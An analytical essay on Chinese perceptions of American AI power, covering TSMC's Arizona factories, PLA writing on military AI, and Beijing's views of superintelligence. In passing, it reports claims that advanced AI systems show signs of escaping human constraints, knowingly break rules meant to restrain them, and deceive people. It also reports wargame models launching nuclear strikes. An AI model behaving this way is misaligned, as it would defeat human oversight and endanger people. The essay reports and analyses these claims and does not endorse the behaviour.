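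Mainland accounts begin by accusing Washington of emptying Taiwan of its industry. On January 14, 2026, Zhu called the coming trade deal "economic plunder" and a scheme to "bleed" the island by using high tariffs as pressure, according to a translation in Taiwan Security Monitor's *Taiwan Affairs Office*. A week later another spokesperson, Peng Qing'en, cited reports that labour at TSMC's American plants cost more than twice as much as in Taiwan and that the plants' gross profit margin was one-eighth as high (Taiwan Security Monitor). Peng's figures imply that TSMC would not have expanded there without pressure. But they were becoming dated, as the first factory was contributing to TSMC's profits by July, according to *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026).

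Beijing accuses the DPP of handing Taiwan's chip industry to the United States in exchange for protection. In July 2026, spokesperson Chen Binhua said the party was using TSMC's investment as a "token of allegiance" in its pursuit of independence. The China Daily article *Hollowing out of TSMC not beneficial for Taiwan* (Zhang and Shi, 2025) calls the factories a "protection fee".

The argument ends with the claim that the United States will never protect Taiwan. Zhang and Shi quote Zou Zhiqiang, an official of a US-based group that favours unification, who expects Washington to use Taiwan against the mainland and then drop it "like a disposable piece on the chessboard". Zou adds that in a crisis the United States would no longer have to worry about its chip industry.

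American officials have supplied some of the evidence for the first two steps. According to Asia Times, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in September 2025 that Taiwan should move half of its chipmaking to the United States. The Commerce Department described TSMC's extra $100 billion in July 2026 as a result of the trade deal. USTR's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* promises Taiwan favourable treatment on chip tariffs, "taking into account Taiwan's economic and national security alignment". Washington plainly wants the factories and has used tariffs to get them, but Beijing's claims that this amounts to plunder and will end in abandonment go far beyond this evidence.

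### The intended audiences

The Taiwan Affairs Office addresses much of this argument to people in Taiwan. On December 10, 2025, Chen Binhua said he hoped they would "unite and take action" against the pro-American conduct of President Lai Ching-te's government (Taiwan Security Monitor). Reporters at the office's briefings often cite a worry in Taiwan that TSMC is becoming "USMC", and the spokesperson says the worry is justified.

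The fear predates the office's campaign. In November 2022 the Taiwan FactCheck Center (2022) examined a message circulating on Taiwanese phones, claiming that the DPP had sold TSMC to the United States and that taxpayers were paying for the move. TSMC replied that it was bearing the cost. Ma Ying-jeou, a former president from the opposition, has called the Arizona investment "protection money". Zhang and Shi cite a February 2025 survey in which more than 80% of Taiwanese respondents opposed transferring TSMC's advanced technology to the United States. Beijing can therefore use an argument that many Taiwanese already find persuasive.

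Turning Taiwanese voters against the DPP and against reliance on Washington would serve unification whatever Chinese leaders thought about American AI. The office would probably make the same accusations whether Beijing feared American dominance, saw only ordinary competition, or paid little attention to either, so its statements are very weak evidence of what Beijing fears.

The prediction that Washington will abandon Taiwan is even weaker. If American factories made Washington less willing to fight for Taiwan, Beijing would have reason to welcome them. Mainland commentators who make this prediction are telling Taiwanese readers what to fear.

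Beijing may also have a real grievance, since it regards Taiwan as part of China and can see TSMC's best factories as a national asset that is leaving the country. But it could be angry about losing an industry without expecting the United States to dominate AI.

### The Chinese wording

The office's language is largely formulaic. On December 2, 2026, Zhu Fenglian answered a question about a reported TSMC plan to spend $22.6 billion on a plant in Texas. In the Chinese text published by CCTV News, Zhu warned that outside forces would leave Taiwan's chip industry 掏空 ("hollowed out"). Zhu said the DPP was content to be a 棋子 ("pawn") against China and a 提款机 ("ATM") for American manufacturing. Peng had used the same two metaphors about Arizona in January. Since the phrases fit any Taiwanese factory in America, they reveal little about how Beijing judges a particular one.

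One phrase in both statements does concern American strategy. Taiwan Security Monitor translates it in Peng's statement as "using Taiwan to contain China". Zhu's Chinese text has 以台制华, in which 制 means to check or control. That verb is broader than 遏制, the usual Chinese term for containment, so English readers may think the slogan makes a more specific accusation than it does.

Zhang Han, a spokesperson for China's Taiwan Affairs Office, blamed Taipei almost entirely for TSMC's extra $100 billion investment in Arizona. 钛媒体's *台积电将在美国亚利桑那州加码投资1000亿美元，国台办：受害的不仅是产业未来* reports that on July 22, 2026, Zhang called the DPP the chief culprit and said that ordinary people's livelihoods would suffer. As reported, Zhang did not accuse Washington of containing China or mention AI.

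Foreign-language editions also differ in tone. On August 3, 2026, People's Daily Online's Japanese edition ran an illustrated item with a headline about the American "harvesting" (刈り取り) of Taiwan's chip capacity. Two days later, the English edition published a similar item by the same cartoonist under the milder headline "U.S. pressure threatens Taiwan's chip industry" (People's Daily Online's *Clued-in* (2026)). The English headline omits the idea of a strong country reaping what a weaker one had grown.

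The office came closer to the dominance view when it discussed chips the mainland might be unable to buy. In November 2026 Taipei was considering tighter controls on exports of advanced chips and other technology. Xinhua's *Mainland slams Taiwan's DPP authorities for sacrificing island's interests to follow US* (2026) reports that Zhu replied that the mainland was committed to self-reliance, and spoke of attempts to "contain and blockade" its development.

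| Mainland account | What it suggests about the United States |
|---|---|
| Washington is plundering Taiwan | It wants factories and jobs, which fits ordinary rivalry. |
| Taipei is paying for protection | Very little, because the accusation is mainly about the DPP. |
| Washington will discard Taiwan | It is selfish and unreliable, whatever its aims in AI. |
| Taiwan is a pawn against China | It wants to hold China back, which fits both rivalry and a dominance bid. |
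| Taiwan's export controls help to blockade the mainland | It is denying China technology, which is part of the case for a dominance bid. |

### Taiwanese and American replies

The DPP rejects the idea that TSMC is becoming American. Its March 2025 memo, *有關台積電新階段海外投資備忘*, argued that Taiwan's chip industry had grown in research, technology and output while TSMC built plants abroad. The memo added that the government is a major TSMC shareholder and reviews every large foreign project. Cheng Li-chiun, who led the trade talks, said in October 2025 that Taiwan had never agreed to Lutnick's proposed even split and would not.

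Officials and company executives also give a commercial explanation. Taiwan's economics minister argued in September 2026 that Taiwanese companies had to expand because global chip revenue could double to $2 trillion by 2030, according to Taipei Times' *Taiwan firms plan new US investment* (2026). Wei attributed the July 2026 investment to strong demand from American customers. TSMC also continues to expand in Taiwan. News that it would build three more packaging plants in Chiayi, in the south, came out on the same day as Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan, U.S. are semiconductor partners, not rivals* (2026).

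Customer demand and American pressure probably both contributed to TSMC's expansion in Arizona. TSMC hurried its second factory because customers asked it to, but the Commerce Department itself credits the trade deal for the latest investment, and Taiwan negotiated that deal under threat of tariffs.

Some of the replies do more to connect Taiwan with American dominance than the Taiwan Affairs Office does. The DPP memo presents the American plants as part of a worldwide move towards supply chains without China. In November 2026 Taiwan's foreign minister, Lin Chia-lung, published a *Foreign Affairs* article subtitled "Washington Cannot Achieve Tech Dominance on Its Own". China Money Network's *Taiwan Casts Itself as Essential U.S. Tech Partner in China AI Race* (2026) summarises Lin's case that Taiwan is an "indispensable" partner in the AI contest with China. The State Department replied that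 TSMC's investment would "support our leadership in technologies critical to our national security". The White House used the word "dominance" in the title of *President Trump Delivers Historic Investment in American Technological Dominance* (2026).

A mainland spokesperson could have quoted Lin to link TSMC's American factories to a bid for AI dominance. But CCTV's published version of Zhu's answer on Texas a month later mentions neither AI nor dominance. Linking the factories to AI dominance may have seemed less useful for an audience worried about jobs and abandonment.

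### War, leverage and the supply of AI chips

American analysts have considered strategic consequences that the Taiwan Affairs Office leaves aside. Many start from the "silicon shield", the idea that chips protect Taiwan from attack. Domino Theory divides the idea into two parts: China would not risk its own chip supply, and the United States might fight to save its supply. American export controls have already weakened the first part, and factories in Arizona could weaken the second. The Jamestown Foundation's *Star Hostage* warns that American support for Taiwan could suffer if TSMC lost its leading position.

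China could also have less to gain from attacking Taiwan if the United States no longer needed the island's chips. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) point out in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* that Beijing could slow American AI by cutting off those chips, but only while the United States depends on them. In August 2025 they expected that dependence to last until at least 2030, partly because chips made in Arizona still had to go to Taiwan for advanced packaging. TSMC began early work on its first Arizona packaging plant in 2026.

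By this reasoning, the risk is greatest before the American factories are ready. Chinese leaders who feared an imminent and lasting American lead would see a "shrinking window of opportunity" to disrupt it. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick think political considerations will still matter most to Beijing, and they are not convinced that its leaders expect such a lead.

Only Zou, among the mainland officials and commentators quoted above, took up these questions, and used the point about American independence to frighten Taiwanese readers. Zhu Jing's article on the CHIPS Act and the academic's warning about an AI "knockout game" touch on related subjects. Chinese strategists may discuss the closing window in restricted publications. If they argue there that the Arizona factories would secure America's supply of AI chips, or deprive Beijing of a way to interrupt it, that would be much better evidence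 of fear of American dominance than the public complaints about plunder.

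## How the Chinese military reads American military AI

Most of what the People's Liberation Army (PLA) publishes on American AI is about falling behind. Officers and defence researchers worry that American forces will see, decide and shoot faster than their own. Only a few describe an AI lead so large that China could not fight back. The PLA's view is in places darker than the commerce ministry's, as one would expect, because armed forces have to prepare for what a rival could do as well as for what it intends. Many of the PLA's writers also want money or reform at home, and citing an American threat helps them ask for it.

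### The American programmes

In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a program to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones within two years to offset China's larger numbers of ships and missiles. Its successors include the Drone Dominance Program, which buys small attack drones in bulk. In May 2025 Trump announced Golden Dome, a planned missile shield over the whole United States, with some interceptors in space.

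Fudan University's AI governance centre describes seven "Pace-Setting Projects" in the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, which covers far more than drones. The projects, including Swarm Forge, Agent Network and Ender's Foundry, aim to help the armed forces adopt new models, test them and act on intelligence faster. The Pentagon presented the strategy as a way to secure American dominance in military AI. In June Trump told the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). In September he announced an "AI force", and the portal China.com said the American military's transformation was speeding up.

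At a Breitbart News event in August, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said he wanted to win before the fighting began, which meant using military AI for deterrence, according to Sputnik's Chinese edition. Deterrence is usually a defensive aim, because an enemy that expects to lose will not attack. But a country certain to win any war could also dictate terms without fighting, so a Chinese officer could take the remark as reassurance or as a threat.

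### Iran, Anthropic and "absolute military hegemony"

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel began striking Iran, and American forces used AI in the campaign. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* argues that the war showed how AI can speed up the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to hitting it. Chuanguan News, a provincial outlet in Sichuan, called the war the first in which a large AI model was used in the command centre and throughout the combat system.

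The Pentagon had quarrelled with Anthropic days earlier. ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW* recounts that on February 23 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company remove Claude's safeguards so the military could use it without restriction. Trump then barred Anthropic from federal contracts. The dispute concerned limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to the Atlantic Council's *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US*. Citizen Digital's *China warns US AI military use can create 'Terminator' world* notes that Claude was the Pentagon's most widely deployed frontier model at the time.

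The episode gave Chinese observers evidence for two different conclusions. An American company had refused its own military, which suggests that the state and the AI industry are not working to a single plan. But the government punished it for refusing, which weakens the argument that private ownership restrains Washington. ChinaTalk quotes one reaction, that idealists like Anthropic are "destined to be crushed under the wheels of power".

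On March 11 a journalist asked Jiang Bin, the spokesperson for China's Defence Ministry, about the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use. Jiang replied that letting algorithms decide who lives and dies could bring about the catastrophe in *The Terminator*. According to the ministry's Chinese text, Jiang also said China opposed using an advantage in AI to seek 绝对军事霸权, or "absolute military hegemony". China Daily's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026), which carries Xinhua's English report, leads with human control of weapons instead.

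"Absolute military hegemony" is the closest a Chinese military spokesperson has come to describing a bid for dominance. But Jiang used the phrase in answer to a question less than two weeks after the United States attacked a country friendly to China. The ministry would probably have condemned American conduct strongly whether or not its generals expected the United States to gain a decisive lead.

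When a journalist raised the American military's wide use of AI again on September 24, Jiang repeated the principle of human control and did not criticise Washington in the answer Sina Finance published. Xi's visit to the United States between July and October may explain the milder tone, and may also explain the commerce ministry's. The two governments went further in November, when Trump and Xi agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions, according to Lawder and Chiacu (2026), in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

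In early March, a television journalist asked the Chinese foreign ministry about reported talks between the Pentagon and AI companies on automated reconnaissance of China's power grids and other sensitive networks. The tools would look for flaws to exploit in a conflict. In the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks* (2026), Mao Ning calls the United States "the leading source of instability in cyberspace". The journalist also quoted a person familiar with the Pentagon's position, who described the plan as a response to what China was doing. If both descriptions are sincere, this is a small example of a security spiral, in which each side sees the other as the source of the threat.

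### The Lancaster study of 140 articles

Spokespeople's answers show what the military wants foreigners to hear. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, a study from Lancaster University in England, provides the most systematic evidence of what the military's researchers tell one another. It covers all 140 articles from 1988 to 2022 in CNKI, China's largest academic database, that had both "intelligent" (智能) and "military" (军事) in their titles. Together they contain more than 800,000 Chinese characters. Most of the articles' authors were officers, defence engineers, policy analysts and academics, and most worked for military institutes, universities or companies.

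The study combines a reading of all 140 articles with software that counted words and found those that most often came just before or after "USA". The counts show how much attention the United States received. The study does not describe a method for scoring each article's attitude, so its conclusions about anxiety and admiration rest on the reading.

Ninety of the articles, or 64%, mentioned the United States. Its name was among the 20 most frequent words and appeared more often than the names of all other countries combined. The writers also examined Russia, Japan, Britain and Israel, among others. The words near "USA" were usually about American research, national defence and combat, or what the United States "publishes" and "proposes".

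American events also seem to have set the timing. The first article, in 1988, described American work on computer systems that help commanders decide, and urged China to have "some sense of urgency". Interest then stayed low until 2015. It rose after three developments:

- In late 2014 Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel introduced the "Third Offset" strategy, which many Chinese writers saw as a plan to use AI to preserve American military superiority.
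- In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, defeated a leading human player of the board game Go.
- Later that year the White House published two reports on AI, which Chinese strategists took as a sign that Washington was about to make AI a national strategy.

AlphaGo had no military purpose, yet the most cited article in the sample was about its military potential. A foreign company's civilian success looked to Chinese officers like progress towards automated command, which illustrates the problem of dual-use distinguishability. Hu Xiaofeng of the PLA's National Defence University, who co-wrote the article, wrote elsewhere that China had been able to catch up gradually in mechanised and computerised warfare. In AI, Hu warned, "Once we can’t catch up, we may never catch up", because a war might not leave enough time.

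The study concludes that Chinese writers in this literature measure their own forces against those of the United States, copy American ideas and terms, and worry that the gap is widening. Most thought China was behind the United States, and a 2017 article ranked it behind Israel and Russia as well in the practical use of military AI. They wanted to narrow the gap and wrote much less about overtaking the United States. American commentary in the same years often claimed that China was already winning.

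These findings support the view that American measures influence Chinese policy, but the sample is biased. People who write articles about military AI tend to believe in it, and the study found very few sceptics. The number of articles also grew around the time of China's 2017 AI plan, which gave researchers another reason to write about the subject. The study does not treat the articles as the military's official position. It stops in 2022, so it covers almost none of the reaction to the chip controls and nothing on the Iran war.

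### An adversary's surprise strike

In January 2025, Hu returned to the danger of never catching up, in a PLA Daily article with a colleague from the National Defence University. The article, *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025), considers artificial general intelligence rather than the military AI of the day. Hu held the rank of major general and designed the PLA's first large computer war-gaming system.

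Rong and Hu expect such AI not only to improve existing weapons but also to speed up science and make swarms of autonomous weapons strong in attack and hard to defend against. If attack has the advantage, they write, the best defence is to strike first, which would create "new security dilemmas" and make war more likely. The Chinese officers describe Jervis's doubly dangerous world in nearly the same terms he did. They also suggest that the weaker side in such a war might have no chance to act.

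They are less sure that the technology would deter anyone. Keeping humans in charge of firing would remove much of the deterrent effect, but a government that handed the decision to the technology might lose control. They cite a war-gaming experiment in which large language models suddenly launched nuclear attacks. They add that governments lack experience with such systems and could easily overestimate those of an opponent. The article closes with two priorities: learning to work with AGI and guarding against "an adversary’s AGI surprise strike".

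Rong and Hu do not identify the adversary or discuss a threat to China's own nuclear forces. Still, their article comes closer than anything else in the open military press to describing a fear of a sudden and decisive American lead. It is limited evidence because it was a signed essay on an inside page, which carries much less authority than an editorial or a commentator article. Its English translator found no follow-up, and later PLA discussion moved to practical matters such as procurement and the use of DeepSeek's models.

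### Commanders, purges and machines

PLA Daily itself has mostly focused instead on who should make decisions when machines can make them faster. In *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (War on the Rocks, 2026), Lim, a political scientist at Aoyama Gakuin University in Tokyo, analysed more than 145,000 of the newspaper's articles from January 2018 to June 2026. He selected about 57,000 that dealt with AI, command or party control and searched their full text for combinations of keywords. He counted an article as affirming human command if it explicitly gave the final decision, or responsibility for it, to a commander rather than a machine.

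| PLA Daily articles | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioning AI, "intelligentization" or unmanned systems | 967 | 2,513 |
| Explicitly affirming the commander's final authority | 45 | 153 |
| Linking AI to data quality or training data | 9 | 77 |

Affirmations of human command grew slightly faster than coverage of AI, but in 2025 they still appeared in only about one in sixteen of the articles that mentioned AI. They usually rested on the military argument that only a person can bear the risks and responsibility of war, and far less often on party control. The Star's *China’s military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025) quotes an article from December 31, 2024 that takes the same position, that AI should be "enhancing rather than replacing human agency".

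Lim treats the repetition as evidence of a position the institution has committed itself to, not of what officers privately believe. But the repetition does suggest that Jiang's remarks on human control were more than an argument to use against Washington, because the PLA had been telling its own soldiers the same thing since at least 2018.

Lim considers this position alongside Xi's purges. By January 2026 Xi had removed five of the six people he appointed in 2022 to the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. In Foreign Affairs in March 2026, Bresnick and two colleagues drew on thousands of PLA procurement requests to suggest that the leadership may want AI to make up for weak and inexperienced officers. Lim found almost no support in PLA Daily for using AI this way. He also found that the newspaper discusses bad data and false reporting, but never the possibility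 that frightened officers will feed false reports into the military's AI systems.

If Xi wants AI because he distrusts his officers, he would want it even if the United States had no Replicator and no AI strategy. This is a stronger argument for the sceptics than the one about industrial policy, because it gives China's military programme a purpose that American restraint could not remove. But it remains a hypothesis about motives, and Xi could both distrust his officers and fear American AI.

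PLA writers also worry that the technology will fail them. In June 2026 a PLA Daily article warned that "AI sycophancy", the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear, was a "severe threat" that could confirm commanders' prejudices and lead to strategic miscalculation (Liu 2026, *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*). CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* had earlier found that Chinese experts were concerned about network security, communications in a major war, military data, advanced sensors and weak testing standards. These problems give the PLA reason to doubt that it could match American forces soon.

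### Xi's instruction and the uses of an American threat

On July 30, 2026, Xi told a Politburo study session that the PLA should "strengthen the military application of unmanned intelligent technologies" and "gradually build an intelligent military system". Varma (2026), in *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military*, quotes the remarks from Xinhua. They are among the most authoritative evidence on Chinese policy, and they give official backing to intelligentized warfare, the PLA's term for war in which AI shapes command, targeting and unmanned weapons. As reported, Xi did not mention the United States. The word "gradually" also suggests that he does not think a rival is about to gain an insurmountable lead.

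At a briefing the same day, Jiang told reporters that China firmly opposed starting "a new arms race" in AI, Xinhua reported. A government can sincerely want to avoid an arms race while preparing not to lose one, though an American who holds the deterrence model would see hypocrisy in Jiang's statement. The Pentagon, too, describes its own programmes as deterrence and China's as a threat.

The August issue of China Military Science, the journal of the Academy of Military Sciences, carried an article by Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, head of the PLA's Army Engineering University. According to the Ukrainian site InternetUA, Zhu urged the PLA to collect huge amounts of combat data, let algorithms draw up the best plans and use AI to automate decisions in real time. A second article in the same issue proposed closer cooperation between commanders and machines. Zhu's proposal calls for more automation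 than PLA Daily's usual line, so the military's thinkers have not agreed on how much machines should decide.

Articles like these describe American military AI and also argue for a Chinese response. In a 2017 article in the Lancaster sample, Wang Li wrote that the United States had released the Third Offset strategy to widen its lead over potential opponents, and that "Being backward means being under the control of others." Wang concluded that China "urgently needs to catch up" through military AI research. Wang worked for China Electronics Technology Group, a state company that makes defence electronics and would expect to carry out some of that research.

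A warning from an author with an interest in the budget may still be true, but it is weaker evidence of what the author believed. The same applies to warnings from reformers, who can use American examples to criticize old habits in training or procurement without directly accusing Chinese commanders. Even the complaints about poor data and weak testing may be requests for better laboratories.

Some writing is harder to explain as a bid for funding. Li Hao and Du Yanbo argued in 2022 that reforms based on an inflated idea of AI could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder" to the PLA. People seeking money for military AI would not normally say so, although officers defending older branches might. Rong and Hu's doubts about whether anyone could control AGI also go beyond what a funding request needs.

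Americans use China in the same way. The Lancaster study points out that warnings about Chinese AI had become an argument for a "whole-of-nation" effort in the United States and helped motivate the chip controls. Each military can therefore find statements in the other's appeals for money that look like plans to win.

### Which danger the writers fear

The PLA could fear three different things about American AI, and each would lead China to prepare in a different way.

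| Danger | Where it appears | What China would do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Defeat on the battlefield | The Lancaster sample and much of the commentary on Iran | Buy drones and decision aids, improve training and copy American methods |
| Loss of the nuclear deterrent | Official objections to Golden Dome, but rarely in writing on AI | Build more warheads, hide launchers better and seek limits on missile defence |
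| General AI dominance | Jiang's phrase about hegemony, and Rong and Hu's surprise strike | Race to build the most advanced AI, seek limits on it or prepare to sabotage American projects |

Among the PLA's possible fears about American AI, battlefield defeat has the most support in the open record. Most Chinese military writers compare the two sides on particular tasks, such as processing intelligence, planning fire or controlling drones, and assume that China can improve at them with effort. They propose remedies suited to continued competition. This suggests that the PLA takes American AI very seriously, but it does not show that the PLA expects to be left defenceless.

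The near silence about nuclear forces is harder to interpret. In May 2025 the foreign ministry said that Golden Dome would upset the global strategic balance, so Beijing does worry about its deterrent. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes how AI could add to the danger by exposing submarines and mobile launchers. Bresnick and colleagues found that the PLA is itself developing AI for undersea tracking, so its planners presumably understand what similar American systems could do. They would have good reason not to discuss it in a newspaper. Lim's caution about missing topics also applies here, because the silence may reflect limits on what officers can publish.

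The fear of general dominance has the least evidence behind it, with one phrase from a spokesperson and a speculative essay by two professors. But the three dangers can overlap. Hu thought that a country that fell behind in military AI might never recover, and a permanent battlefield advantage would differ little from dominance. If other officers come to share his forecast, the PLA could move from fearing a battlefield advantage to fearing general dominance without changing its view of what Washington wants.

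## Whether Beijing thinks superintelligence is the aim

The American AI buildup threatens China's survival only if AI can give one country decisive superiority. How alarmed Beijing is should therefore depend on whether its leaders see AI as an industrial technology, in which China could catch up later, or expect it to improve itself far beyond human ability.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that a decisive advantage of this kind could turn a world of independent states into a hierarchy. They also report doubts from the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence, and from other analysts, who expect spies to erase any lead. Rendall et al. think officials with no experience of superintelligence will probably dismiss it as science fiction,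 which makes a preventive attack on a rival's data centres less likely. That could change if a rival's best systems were visibly improving themselves.

Chinese leaders would fear an American bid for superintelligence only if they believed that superintelligence was possible soon, that a government could control it and use it against rivals, and that Washington was trying to build it. Chinese warnings about AI safety mostly show that people in Beijing take the possibility seriously. They contain little about American aims, and an AI that nobody could control would not help Washington either.

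### AI as an industrial technology

Official Chinese plans, from the 2017 AI plan to AI Plus, treat AI mainly as a way to raise productivity. China has not announced a national goal of building superintelligence.

Xi's descriptions of AI follow the same pattern. In July 2026 he spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai about technologies that connect devices, let people and machines work together and join industries, according to the party journal Qiushi. He called on countries to make AI a source of common prosperity and common security.

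Some Chinese scholars have treated talk of human extinction as an American way of framing AI risk. An essay from Tsinghua CISS, which Inquirer also published as *AI’s greatest risk* (September 2025), argues that each power defines AI risk to suit its own position. On this account, the American emphasis on "existential risks" from the most advanced models presents Silicon Valley companies as both the source of danger and essential partners in controlling it. China prefers to call AI safety a global public good, which supports its case against leaving the rules to a few countries.

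China's leaders would have reason to emphasize industrial applications even if they believed in superintelligence, because China has much less computing power than the United States and a much larger manufacturing sector. An interest in industry also does not exclude more ambitious research. The *2025 Annual Overview & Action Recommendations* (2025), from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, has chapters titled "Industrial Intelligence Transformation" and "Multi-Path Exploration of AGI".

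### Warnings and ambitions in 2025 and 2026

Chinese officials were warning about loss of control before 2025. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, who told the Security Council in 2023 that AI must not become "a runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to stop it. In January 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned at Davos that reckless competition between countries would lead to a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. In the July 2026 speech, Xi called for measures "to forestall loss of control" and said AI must always remain under human control.

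MIRI, an American research institute concerned with the dangers of superintelligence, chose these statements to show that China is willing to coordinate. If Xi had spoken publicly of superintelligence or human extinction, MIRI would have had good reason to quote him. Its memo therefore suggests that China's top leaders had publicly accepted the danger of losing control of AI but had not described AI as a route to world domination.

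The Chinese scientist Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, warned in June 2025 that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people". Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told an April 2026 panel with the American senator Bernie Sanders that nobody had a practical way to keep superintelligence safe. According to Pekingnology's transcript, he also referred to a statement calling for a stop to superintelligence and named Xue Lan among the people behind it. Xue chairs the national expert committee on AI governance, so the idea of stopping superintelligence has reached people who advise the government. In June 2026 a Fudan University centre published Yang et al. (2026), *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI*, whose title uses artificial superintelligence (ASI) as the name of an era.

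Chinese laboratories are also discussing AI that improves itself. According to *Trump on superintelligence*, a post by jacquesthibs (2026) on the forum LessWrong, Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, "a very plain idea". Hendrycks and colleagues consider this the fast way to superintelligence, so an American official could see Zhipu's plan as the start of a Chinese bid for it.

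But companies have commercial reasons to announce such plans, and they do not set national policy. The LessWrong post offers the impression that Chinese AI companies are "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning they are convinced AI will match people at most mental work but not that it will far surpass them. Someone with that view would expect great economic change, but not necessarily that one country would gain permanent control.

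### The Qiushi essay of November 2026

On November 16, 2026, Qiushi published an essay titled, in translation, "How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance", which discusses an intelligence explosion and human survival. On November 27, the journal's website republished part of it as "What practical challenges does global AI governance face?", and some foreign readers know it by that title.

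The essay starts from the industrial view, calling AI a strategic technology that is leading a new industrial transformation. It then lists risks that cross borders, including faked recordings of politicians, automated attacks on water and power systems, and algorithms that escalate a military conflict by mistake. The gravest warning comes last:

- The most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints.
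- During an intelligence explosion, AI may develop goals that differ from what humans expect.
- This could even create major risks that threaten human survival.

The essay does not say which models have shown these signs. Rendall and colleagues cite several investigations from the summer of 2026, including one into a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents, as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules meant to restrain them.

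The Chinese term for the intelligence explosion, 智能爆发, makes the essay's prediction somewhat ambiguous. According to the LessWrong post, some Chinese readers understand it more loosely as an "intelligence burst", which could just mean rapid progress. The stronger reading fits the essay better, because an earlier passage says that advanced AI agents show signs of continuous self-evolution and that older methods cannot predict the limits of their abilities.

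Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk in an outlet that authoritative, according to the post. Two years earlier, Sheehan (2024) had found that AI safety had become a higher priority for Beijing but remained tied up with geopolitical competition. A Xinhua survey of AI governance from July 2026, four months before the essay appeared, supports his view of the essay. The survey discussed false answers, leaked data and Anthropic's Mythos model, but attributed the warning that AI might turn on humanity to the scientist Geoffrey Hinton. Qiushi made such a warning without attributing it to a foreigner.

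The essay's authority is limited. It is signed Qing Yuan, with no title or affiliation, and it ranks below Xi's speech, which it quotes as its guide. The LessWrong post says some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. Still, the website repeated the passage on human survival eleven days later, so the editors evidently did not consider the passage a mistake.

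Elsewhere in the essay, Qing Yuan accuses "certain countries", plainly meaning the United States above all, of treating AI as a security matter and a political tool, imposing repeated rounds of export controls, splitting the AI supply chain and bypassing the United Nations to form exclusive clubs. Qing Yuan says this has widened the gap between rich and poor countries and reduced trust between the great powers, making it harder for them to cooperate on military AI, the sharing of open-source technology and joint risk assessment.

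The website republished the essay as two extracts, with the warning about human survival in one and the attack on export controls in the other. Someone who read only one of them could conclude that Beijing was mainly afraid of AI, or mainly angry with Washington.

In the full text, the threat to survival comes from AI itself and endangers all of humanity. Qing Yuan describes the United States as an obstacle to managing that danger, but never suggests that Washington might control a superintelligence and use it to subdue China. The essay is therefore evidence that the party allows discussion of an intelligence explosion, but very weak evidence that it expects an American bid for dominance. The essay is also addressed partly to foreign governments, so it would be unlikely to include an admission that China might soon be defenceless.

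The proposed remedies do not suggest much urgency either. Qing Yuan wants to leave industry room to experiment, and wants cooperation to start with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. Qing Yuan may simply think that rivals cannot yet agree on anything harder. But a leadership that expected an intelligence explosion within months would probably want to discuss that first.

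The essay could still affect how Beijing sees American power. Officials who accept that AI might improve itself very quickly accept one of the main premises behind the fear of a sudden American lead. They would then need to decide whether anyone could control such an AI.

### "Super intelligence" in one text and "AI" in the other

On September 22, 2026, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the American government would now call artificial intelligence "super intelligence" in its documents, because "artificial" made the technology sound fake. *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump hoped the rest of the world would follow, promised to encourage the technology and rejected global control of it. TPM's *Trump’s Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026) refers to an executive order on the subject from the same month.

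The new name had a domestic purpose. Novaknown's *Trump Made Big Tech's 'Super Intelligence' Pitch Official* (2026) cites a poll in which 68% of respondents backed a bill to slow AI, and quotes Axios as saying that Trump and technology executives were trying to "shed AI's toxic branding". On October 8 Trump wrote that anyone who used the term "Artificial Intelligence" was "THE ENEMY!"

By then the name had entered diplomacy. Xi made a state visit to Washington the same week as Trump's UN speech, and both governments published the results. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes the White House fact sheet, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gives the Chinese version.

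| Subject | White House | Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| The talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | A dialogue on artificial intelligence (AI) |
| Their topic | "Risks and benefits related to SI" | AI-related risks and benefits |
| The emergency channel | For "SI incidents" | For AI-related incidents |
| The name of the technology | Both sides agreed to say "super intelligence" or "SI" | No agreement mentioned |

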